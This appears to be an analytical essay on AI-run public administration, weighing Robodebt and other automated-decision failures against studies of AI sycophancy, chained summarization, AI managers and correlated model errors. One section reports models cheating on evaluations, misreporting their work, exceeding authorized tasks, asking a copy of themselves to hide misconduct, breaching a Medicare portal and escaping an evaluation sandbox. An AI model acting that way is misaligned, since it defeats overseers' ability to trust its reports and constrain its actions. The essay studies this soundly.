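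People with payslips and receipts failed for so long to overturn a computer's figures partly because each of them knew about only one case. A subpostmaster with a £5,000 shortfall might be a thief, and it is hard to tell from a single branch. Bad software is a much more likely explanation when a thousand subpostmasters have shortfalls, but only the Post Office could see all thousand. The same was true of the tribunal rulings in Australia. In both cases the evidence would have been conclusive if combined, but the only party able to combine it did not want to.

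Australia has since tried to fix this. Kyrou, a judge, lists provisions that require its new tribunal to publish important rulings and report systemic problems to ministers, and let it order an agency to attend a hearing. They also restore an independent council to monitor administrative law. The council had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also funded Robodebt. Kyrou thinks that with these rules the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. He may be right, though he admits that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle.

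All of this depends on people bringing cases. About 545 tribunal decisions dealt with averaging, in a scheme that claimed money from 433,000 people. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, but nobody had appealed another 62,784. The state found the rest by reviewing every file, which it did only after members of Congress, journalists and lawyers had pressed for it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions without waiting for complaints, and that agencies publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would probably have been enough to expose Robodebt's flaw, which anyone who had worked a casual job could have spotted from a one-paragraph description. It would help less with a large neural network, because a casual worker could learn nothing from the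 published weights.

### How differently human officials decide

It is fairer to compare these systems with real officials, whose decisions can be inconsistent. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American asylum decisions in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 5%. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so differences between the applicants can't explain much of this gap.

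Software that applied one rule would remove this lottery, which would be a real gain. People who drew the second judge suffered an injustice, as Robodebt's victims did, but no Royal Commission investigated most of their cases.

Removing the variation does not make the decisions correct, though. If 40% of a group of applicants deserve asylum, a system that grants it to 5% can treat like cases alike and still be wrong about at least 35% of the applicants. Consistency also makes errors harder to notice. When two judges decide similar cases so differently, everyone can see that at least one of them is making mistakes, even without knowing which. If every judge granted asylum to 5%, nobody would have this reason to investigate.

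Members of the Australian tribunal also disagreed about averaging, which was unfair to the people whose cases were among the 114 in which it was accepted. But the disagreement also meant that people who did not share the department's assumptions tested the method hundreds of times. Copies of a single AI adjudicator might all have accepted it, leaving no adverse rulings to bury. Or they might all have rejected it in the first week, which would have been much better than what the human members did. A state that used one system for every case would risk the first outcome for a chance at the second.

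### An automated payment that mostly works

Some automated administration works so well that few people notice it. The US Social Security Administration uses computers to calculate most retirement pensions from each worker's wage record. The agency rechecks a sample of payments every year, and its inspector general reviews the results. In 2024 the inspector general reported that improper payments across all the agency's programs totaled about $72 billion from 2015 to 2022, or 0.84% of the money paid.

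The errors are rare in retirement pensions and many times more common in Supplemental Security Income, the program for poor people who are old or disabled, although the same agency runs both. A pension depends mainly on lifetime earnings, which the wage record measures. Supplemental Security Income depends on what someone earns and owns in a particular month, which the agency often finds out late or from the recipient.

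This fits Robodebt and MiDAS closely. Yearly wage data work well when a benefit depends on yearly wages, but not when it depends on fortnightly income. An evaluation should check whether a system's data measure the facts on which the law bases the decision before considering how intelligent the system is. A much more intelligent Robodebt with the same tax records still could not have determined what anyone earned in March. At best it would have recognized this and requested the missing information. A modern AI system could be an improvement here, since it could read payslips and contact employers at a scale that the old compliance officers never could.

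The comparison between the two American programs isn't a controlled test. Pensioners' circumstances change less, and staff handle many of the harder cases. The pension system is also ordinary software that applies rules Congress wrote, so its record is weak evidence about a system that learns its own rules.

### What governments have announced and what they have measured

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, and said that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's website. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for it, and the government did not explain at the time how people would oversee Diella's decisions.

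The argument for Diella is the one from Becker and Stigler's model, that a machine has no use for a bribe. But the people who write the tender's requirements, choose what Diella sees and maintain the software can still be bribed. In December 2025, a court put two heads of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated claims of tender-rigging. The allegations concern the agency's officials, not Diella's choices, and house arrest is not proof of guilt. But they suggest that if Diella ever chose the winners, bidders would be tempted to bribe officials at the agency that runs it, where they would need only one accomplice instead of one on each evaluation committee.

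Most government use of AI is more modest and involves drafting, summarizing and searching. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that generative AI uses at selected federal agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year, but this count doesn't measure whether they work. Britain has better evidence, though it is mixed. In 2025 the Government Digital Service reported on a trial with 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation of the same product by the Department for Business and Trade found that staff liked it, but found no robust evidence that they had become more productive.

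The two results are consistent. People may save time on a draft and spend it on something that does not show up in output, or they may overestimate how much they save. Neither trial measured how often a wrong statement in a draft ended up in a decision. That rate is the most important number for judging AI administration, and a ministry could measure it cheaply by having someone recheck a random sample of finished files against the original documents.

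### Power over the draft

Drafting matters because, as Xuechen Niu argues in *The Chancellor Trap* (February 2026), the practical ability to process information tends to pass to whoever selects, routes and drafts the documents. The ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but eventually little else. Niu's examples include Ming emperors who copied out their secretaries' proposed replies.

Niu also compares software that selects documents for an AI model to the palace eunuchs of the Tang dynasty. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, emperors sent orders to their generals through eunuchs because the regular ministries were slow. The eunuchs began as messengers, but in time they decided which reports the emperor saw first. This gave them power over policy without their having to falsify anything. News of a famine could not affect the emperor's decision to approve a campaign if it reached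 him afterward.

Robodebt supports the thesis, but the evidence shows that people insulated the Cabinet from the effects of its policy, whereas Niu attributes this to the automated system. Those who drafted the proposal left out the one fact that would have stopped it, and the Cabinet committee approved it. The adverse rulings never reached the head of the department. So power does go to those who draft documents and decide who sees them, and here it did so without any AI in the drafting. An AI system that summarized legal advice for ministers might have included the warning, but the manager responsible might also have told it what to leave out, which would be easier than misleading a colleague.

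Niu also tests statistically whether digital administration absorbs failures before the public notices them. If it does, countries that digitize more should have fewer publicly recorded failures of AI. The test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online government services and a public database of AI incidents compiled largely from press reports. The outcome is whether the database has any incident for a country in a given year. Niu compares each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as the size of their press, should not affect the result.

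The main estimate is −1.004. The index runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded an incident the following year. This effect is large but uncertain. The estimate rests on 80 observations from ten countries, and its standard error of 0.498 is about half its size. It is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A second method gives a result that is significant at 5%, but it must exclude every country that had incidents in all years or in none, which leaves 48 observations from six countries.

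The data are even thinner than they look, because the United Nations publishes its index every two years, so an annual series can't contain a new measurement for each year. Niu also reports that the index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per person once incidents had become visible, and takes this as a sign that digitization affects whether failures become visible, not how many occur. But that test uses all 80 observations, apparently including the country-years with no incident, so it can't really separate the visibility of failures from their number.

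A simpler explanation is also possible: states with better digital services have fewer failures because they are better run. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, since a government that fixes its mistakes and one that hides them both produce a clean record. This explanation should be the default, because competence in one area usually goes with competence in others. Niu replies that Australia and the Netherlands both scored very high on digital government while Robodebt and the benefits scandal were causing harm. These cases are a good reason not to trust a clean record, but they are not evidence that clean records usually hide something, because nobody writes an inquiry report about a system that worked.

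Niu proposes, among other remedies, that the software log what it leaves out. A welfare system would record which data it used for each case, which it found but excluded, and why. This would help against a modern version of the Tang eunuchs. It would have done little about Robodebt, which never looked for fortnightly payslips, because a log of excluded documents does not list those that nobody thought to request.

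Rechecking closed cases would work better, because it does not depend on the system's own account of what it did. Suppose two agencies each close 10,000 cases in a year with no complaints. An outside reviewer who picked 200 files at random from each and telephoned the people concerned might find two errors in one agency and 140 in the other. That second error rate, 70%, is roughly the share of unappealed fraud findings that Michigan eventually reversed. But the reviewer must be able to reach those people and have something to check the files against, such as a payslip or an employer's memory.

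## Tests of AI models doing an official's work

The software behind Robodebt and MiDAS could compare two records and send a letter. Modern AI models can also do much of a governor's work: giving advice, passing on reports, supervising other systems and carrying out open-ended instructions. Researchers and AI companies have tested models on all four duties. Few of the tests involved government work, and the models were mostly general assistants, so the results suggest how such models would behave if a state appointed them without much further training.

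### Advice that pleases the person asking

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants for sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they looked for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on matters of fact, or copied the user's mistakes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) explains that they traced the sycophancy to training that rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones. A model trained this way resembles Prendergast's "yes men", although it does not work for pay.

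Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they were not at fault. Stanford University (2026) reports that in the published version of the research, the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did on general advice and Reddit prompts.

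The humans in this comparison were mainly strangers on the internet, who lose nothing by telling someone he behaved badly, whereas a courtier who criticized his ruler could be dismissed or executed. The models are more flattering than strangers, but they may be less flattering than the officials they would replace.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 800 people to talk to an AI model about a conflict from their own lives. Those who got a sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose model did not flatter them, and they were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. A ruler who chose an adviser by how good the advice seemed might therefore choose a flatterer.

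Newer models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found that the share of topics on which they reversed their stance ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the much smaller Mistral 7B. But *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which scored how much models validated users in personal and work conflicts, found another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the most sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. A model can keep its stance on a disputed question and still validate a user too readily in a personal conflict. Models tended to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than work conflicts, which is mildly encouraging for their use in a ministry.

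The highest published rates of sycophancy should be interpreted with care. *PARROT* (2025) cites a rate of about 58% from SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how often they change. Most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval counts a model as sycophantic even when it corrects a mistake after a valid challenge, as a good official should. SycEval also misses flattery that accompanies a correct answer.

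A challenge that contains no evidence is a cleaner test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A minister who asked an AI adviser this question to check its answer would learn little from the reply.

### An adviser that never lies

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation to test whether a ruler could solve the problem by forbidding his adviser to say anything false. The user in the model is perfectly rational and updates her beliefs by the laws of probability. In each round, she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at some facts and tells her one of them.

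A harvest example can illustrate their numbers. Suppose the harvest has failed, but the ruler is unsure whether it has. In a bad year 60% of villages report hunger, and in a good year 40% do. Each day the ruler tells his AI adviser what he thinks, and the more confident he is that the harvest was good, the more often he says so. The adviser reads truthful reports from two villages and passes one on unchanged. If it picks at random, the ruler hears good news 40% of the time. If it picks the report that will please him, and he has just said that the harvest was good, it passes on good news unless both villages report hunger, so he hears good news 64% of the time.

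A ruler who believes that the adviser picks at random treats each report as fair evidence. Good news multiplies his odds on a good harvest by 1.5, and bad news divides them by 1.5. Once he is more than about 71% sure that the harvest was good, the agreeable adviser's reports make him surer on average. If the conversation goes on long enough, he becomes 99% sure of a good harvest in about 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% when the adviser does pick at random.

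Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. This happened to half of the users when the chatbot could lie and always tried to please. It happened less often when the chatbot could make only true statements, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one response in ten was sycophantic.

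They then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and let her estimate how sycophantic it was from its answers. This helped a good deal. If the chatbot lied to please her most of the time, she soon noticed and stopped relying on it. A chatbot that told only truths, but selected them to please her, did more damage to warned users than one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than lies.

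Chandra and colleagues suggest that real chatbots are sycophantic in 50–70% of responses, but they take this range from SycEval, which also counts honest corrections as sycophancy. Their simulated user also has no other source of information. The ruler in the harvest story could avoid being misled by visiting a few villages himself, or by asking what share of villages were hungry, since an adviser that could not lie would have to answer 60%. The simulation does show that a rule against false statements is not enough to protect a ruler who lets the adviser choose which true statements he hears.

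People who used a real chatbot did better than the simulation might suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI model before deciding. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their leaning. Yet the chats moved people away from their leanings, bringing those with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

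Conlon and Schwardmann think the model's useful information outweighed its flattery. When they told it to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank until the results no longer differed clearly from having no chat. So a flattering adviser can be better than none, though an equally informed adviser that did not flatter would probably be better still. The participants had only one short conversation about each decision, whereas the false confidence in Chandra and colleagues' simulation builds up over many rounds. A ruler who discussed the same province with the same system every morning for years would be closer to the simulation.

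### Reports that pass through many models

An AI administration might have one model summarize village reports for a second model, which would summarize them for a third. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler chain, in which a model translated a short English text into another language and back, up to 100 times. The study used 150 texts from each of three collections, including BBC news stories, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To measure the loss, a stronger model broke each version into factual claims and checked them against the original.

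In the original version of one story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had received the fine. After 50, the bus had received compensation instead, and there had been an explosion. Each version was fluent and plausible, so a reader who saw only the last one would have had no reason to doubt it. The subjects in Bartlett's experiments who turned an owl into a cat also had no reason to doubt the version they were given.

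The rate of loss depended heavily on the language and the model. For news stories, the accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.004 per round when Llama translated through French and 0.018 when it translated through Thai. With Mistral, it fell by 0.007 for French and 0.038 for Thai. At these rates, six rounds would lower the score by between 2 and 23 percentage points. Williamson's formula gives a loss of 47% over six steps if each step loses a tenth, so even weak models lost much less than that in this task.

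Summaries could be less faithful than translations, however, and if the accuracy score checked only the claims a summary kept, it would miss what the summary left out. The models are also old and small, so 2026 systems would probably translate more faithfully.

Adding a second model did not restore the lost accuracy. When Llama and Mistral took turns at random, the French chain lost accuracy at about the same rate as Mistral alone, and the Thai chain did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. Neither model had the original text, so neither could detect what the previous model had changed. Stricter instructions and less random output settings reduced the loss. As with Williamson's hierarchy, a reader who can open the original report avoids the degradation, though Mohamed and colleagues call it inevitable.

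### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

An empire run by AI would also need AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small trial of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had one of them, named Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into discounts. In the second, Anthropic used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and prices, and appointed a second AI system, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive.

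Seymour set sales targets and required approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

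Human officials do something similar when a ruler cracks down on one kind of theft and they switch to another, but Claudius and Seymour had nothing to gain from it. Anthropic suspects that training them to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius, the shopkeeper, tried to please customers, and Seymour, the manager, which ran on the same underlying model, had the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, both systems responded enthusiastically, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

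Claudius also misjudged who had authority over it. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted the claim. It then announced that a human employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

Procedures worked better than the manager did. When Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, its offers became more realistic. Putting a separate system in charge of making custom clothing, so that each had a clear job, also helped. These measures may have succeeded because they relied less on anyone's judgment.

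Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the management during the same period of Project Vend, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the results. Many of the customers were AI company employees who enjoyed tricking the AI shopkeeper and eventually grew tired of it. People who deal with a tax office would have a stronger motive to trick it and would keep trying.

### Officials that exceed their orders

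An official may finish every task by means his ruler would have forbidden. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The tests were meant to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

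| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The difference between the first and last rows matters most to a ruler. If he could not tell cheating from honest work, he would think his official could handle tasks at least 24 times as long as it really could. The Chinese government was in a similar position when it read its cities' pollution figures before automation.

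METR points out that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the tests. But OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Officials who cover for each other are a familiar danger, and in an AI administration those officials could be copies of the same model.

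In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on both counts.

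The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when it meets obstacles. Rulers had the same difficulty with governors. A governor needed enough freedom to respond to a flood without first writing to the capital, but with too much freedom he could raise his own army. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports how often the model exceeded its limits, so its behavior is hard to compare with its predecessor's or a person's.

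The clearest case outside a test involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal on June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia) and retrieved data that included non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that a minister released in November.

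OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

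Nobody had told the agent to steal, but it had followed the purpose of its instructions and ignored a limit that any human researcher would have recognized. People, however, caused most of the almost three-month delay before Australia learned of the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The Australian government depended on a report from the party at fault, as Beijing did in 1959.

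In another incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, it had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, which let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

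### Whether training will remove the faults

Supporters of AI administration can reply that these faults come from immature technology. An AI company can change a model in weeks and give every copy the improvement, whereas an emperor could not change his governors' characters. Some evidence supports them. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, models that people rated as more capable reversed their stance less often, and all eight closed-source models did so on at most 17.5% of topics. Claudius also improved after Anthropic gave it better instructions and required it to check prices.

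Comparing strong and weak models at one time does not show that the fault is disappearing, though. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, compared successive generations of Google's Gemini models by scoring 8,830 responses to prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more sycophancy, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the generation between them did sharply worse. The first and last scores are close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room to improve. Still, the middle generation shows that a company can release a more capable model that flatters more. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found no clear trend over time.

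Whether companies will try hard enough to reduce sycophancy depends partly on what customers want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model, which gives companies a reason not to fix it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked their model less when it became even more sycophantic, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. People may enjoy some flattery but dislike too much, which would explain both findings. In that case, companies would have a commercial reason to fix the most sycophantic models but not the moderately sycophantic ones. Yet in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, moderately sycophantic models that could lie misled users who had been warned more often than extremely sycophantic ones did.

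Exceeding orders may be harder to train away, because a company might teach the model to hide the behavior instead. If the company caught fewer violations, it could not tell from that alone whether the model was exceeding orders less often or hiding it better. A ruler likewise could not tell from a count of bribery cases whether bribery was rare or his inspectors were bad.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct reassuring in one respect, since a company that notices clumsy cheating would probably also notice a systematic attempt to gain power. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by not training its models on their written reasoning, so that they are less likely to learn to disguise it. This precaution is sensible, but it requires the company to leave faults visible even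 when hiding them would make the model easier to sell.

### Testing a candidate before appointment

The other reply is that a state can test AI officials far more thoroughly than human ones, and the evidence so far partly supports this. Keough put the same 350 prompts to eight models under three sets of conditions. Testing has also screened out at least one unsuitable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld from release because of how it behaved in tests.

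But a test shows only how a model behaves under the test's conditions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts through their chat applications and through the direct connection that software developers use, and the amount of sycophancy depended on the route. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion changed the results substantially. A ministry would therefore have to test a model inside its own software, with the kinds of messages its officials write.

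A model may also recognize that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. It thinks that testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's own access was limited, and its confidentiality agreement let OpenAI review and approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public against relying on the arrangement as formal oversight. A state that bought AI officials from such a company would need stronger rights than METR had.

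Human candidates are easier to judge in some ways. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) argues that a politician can look into a human adviser's record, associates and political commitments, but cannot inspect the data and training that shaped an AI adviser. The AI adviser also has no reputation to protect. This argument overstates the advantage of human advisers, since Mao knew his provincial leaders' records and they still deceived him. Repeated tests of a model can also reveal biases that an interview would miss. However, the paper notes that a model's biases can change from one version to the next. A minister would therefore need to repeat the tests after each update.

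## Whether anyone could find the errors of an AI administration

No test before appointment will catch every fault, so a state run by AI would also need ways to find mistakes in decisions its systems had already made. Disagreement among Miami's asylum judges was a clue that some of their decisions were wrong, but an AI state could not count on such a clue, because copies of one model would mostly agree whether or not they were right.

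### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

Suppose 1,000 officials each estimate the harvest of one of 1,000 equally sized districts, and each estimate is typically 10% too high or too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the national total is typically off by about 0.3%. If the officials are copies of a model that overestimates every harvest by 10%, the errors don't cancel and the total is 10% too high.

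Shared error also affects yes-or-no decisions. Let each of *n* officials decide one case, with a chance *p* of getting it wrong. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the overall error rate, which measures how much that rate swings from one round of decisions to the next, is

p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n].

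Adding officials shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. With *p* at 5% and 1,000 officials, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.7 percentage points if the errors are independent and 12 points if *r* is 0.3. If *r* is 0.3, the standard deviation would still be 12 points with a million officials.

Correlation bunches mistakes together without adding to them, since the average error rate is 5% either way. A country can feed 50 districts whose officials failed to report a bad harvest by taking grain from the other 950, but it may not be able to feed 500. Bunching matters less when each mistake harms only one person. It can even help, since the public is more likely to notice 500 wrongly refused pensions in one week than 50.

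Human officials share errors too. All 22 Chinese provinces in Fan and colleagues' data overstated the 1958 harvest, because their leaders were under the same pressure. AI administration would therefore be worse in this respect only if its errors were more alike than those of the officials it replaced.

Correlation also weakens voting. If three independent judges each err in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in only 2.8%, because at least two of them have to err at once. If the three are identical, the majority is wrong in 10%. Between these extremes, the error rate of *n* judges varies as much as that of

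n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 judges are worth 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a panel is never worth more than 1/*r* independent judges in this sense, however many members it has.

This number does not show how often the majority will be right. According to *Odds Law*, that depends on whether the judges' common weakness ever makes most of them wrong at once. If it never does, a large enough panel still reaches the right answer. But suppose 1,000 models each err in 5% of ordinary benefit claims and in 90% of claims from fishermen, whose income varies with the catch. A vote among them would settle nearly every ordinary claim correctly and nearly every fisherman's claim wrongly, by a large majority in both cases. The vote that Finnveden and colleagues recommend as a protection against random drift would therefore not correct the errors in fishermen's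 claims.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

A state could buy models from several companies instead of relying on copies of one. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and researchers have found that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure on 130 models and also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

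Some of this similarity may be harmless or not real. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often. A mistake in the answer key also looks like a shared error, because every model that answers correctly gets marked wrong. This would distort the results most for the best models, which make few real mistakes.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

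Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

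Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges on the same kind of task, about twice the figure for the models. This estimate is biased in people's favor because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make was not counted. The comparison therefore suggests that people's errors are more varied than those of AI models, but it doesn't show how much more.

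The test closest to an official's work concerns Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that lawyers had checked. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

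The models had to answer from memory, whereas a ministry would presumably let them look up the law. But the test also shows how missing information produces shared errors. Two of the hardest questions concerned a resolution whose text the models did not have. Only one model answered one of them correctly, and none answered the other. Officials who all lack the same document will fail together, as any number of copies of Robodebt's software would have without payslips.

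### How many cases an auditor would have to check

An auditor can find a rare fault by checking enough randomly chosen cases. If the fault affects a share *q* of all cases, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An auditor needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one case in 1,000. The number is the same for a province as for an empire if the fault is equally common everywhere. If the fault affects only speakers of one minority language, the auditor should draw a separate sample of their cases, since a general sample might include very few of them.

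Finding a fault shared by every copy of an AI model takes far fewer audited cases than finding the separate faults of human officials. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a different bad habit that spoils 5% of his decisions. To have a 95% chance of catching a given official's habit, an auditor needs 59 of that official's cases, or 59,000 cases for all 1,000 officials. If 1,000 copies of one model share a single fault that spoils 5% of their decisions, 59 cases are enough for the whole empire, as long as the auditor does not share the fault. The auditor can then search every file for similar cases, and the state can correct all the copies together.

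If the auditor recognizes the fault only with probability *d* when he sees it, his chance of finding it falls to 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ. When *d* is 50%, he needs 6,000 checks instead of 3,000, and when *d* is zero, he will not find it with any number of checks.

An AI auditor may well make the same mistakes as the official it checks. Suppose both err in 8% of cases, with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. When the official is wrong, the auditor will make the same mistake about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for an equally accurate independent auditor. Half of the AI auditor's objections would be mistaken. If it always misses the same kind of error, checking a larger sample of cases will not reveal those errors.

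Goel and colleagues found direct evidence of such leniency. They had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although that model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. The study shows a correlation, and nobody has yet tested whether making a model less similar to its judge, without changing its abilities, lowers its marks.

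AI auditors could still reduce the work, though perhaps not by much. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of independently verified answers needed.

Sampling also fails if the auditor has nothing to compare the file with. Suppose an AI system interviews claimants, writes the only notes and decides from them. If it misunderstood the claimants, an auditor who reads 3,000 files will find 3,000 decisions that follow correctly from the notes. The auditor would have to telephone the claimants to find the error. The subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon data had the same difficulty.

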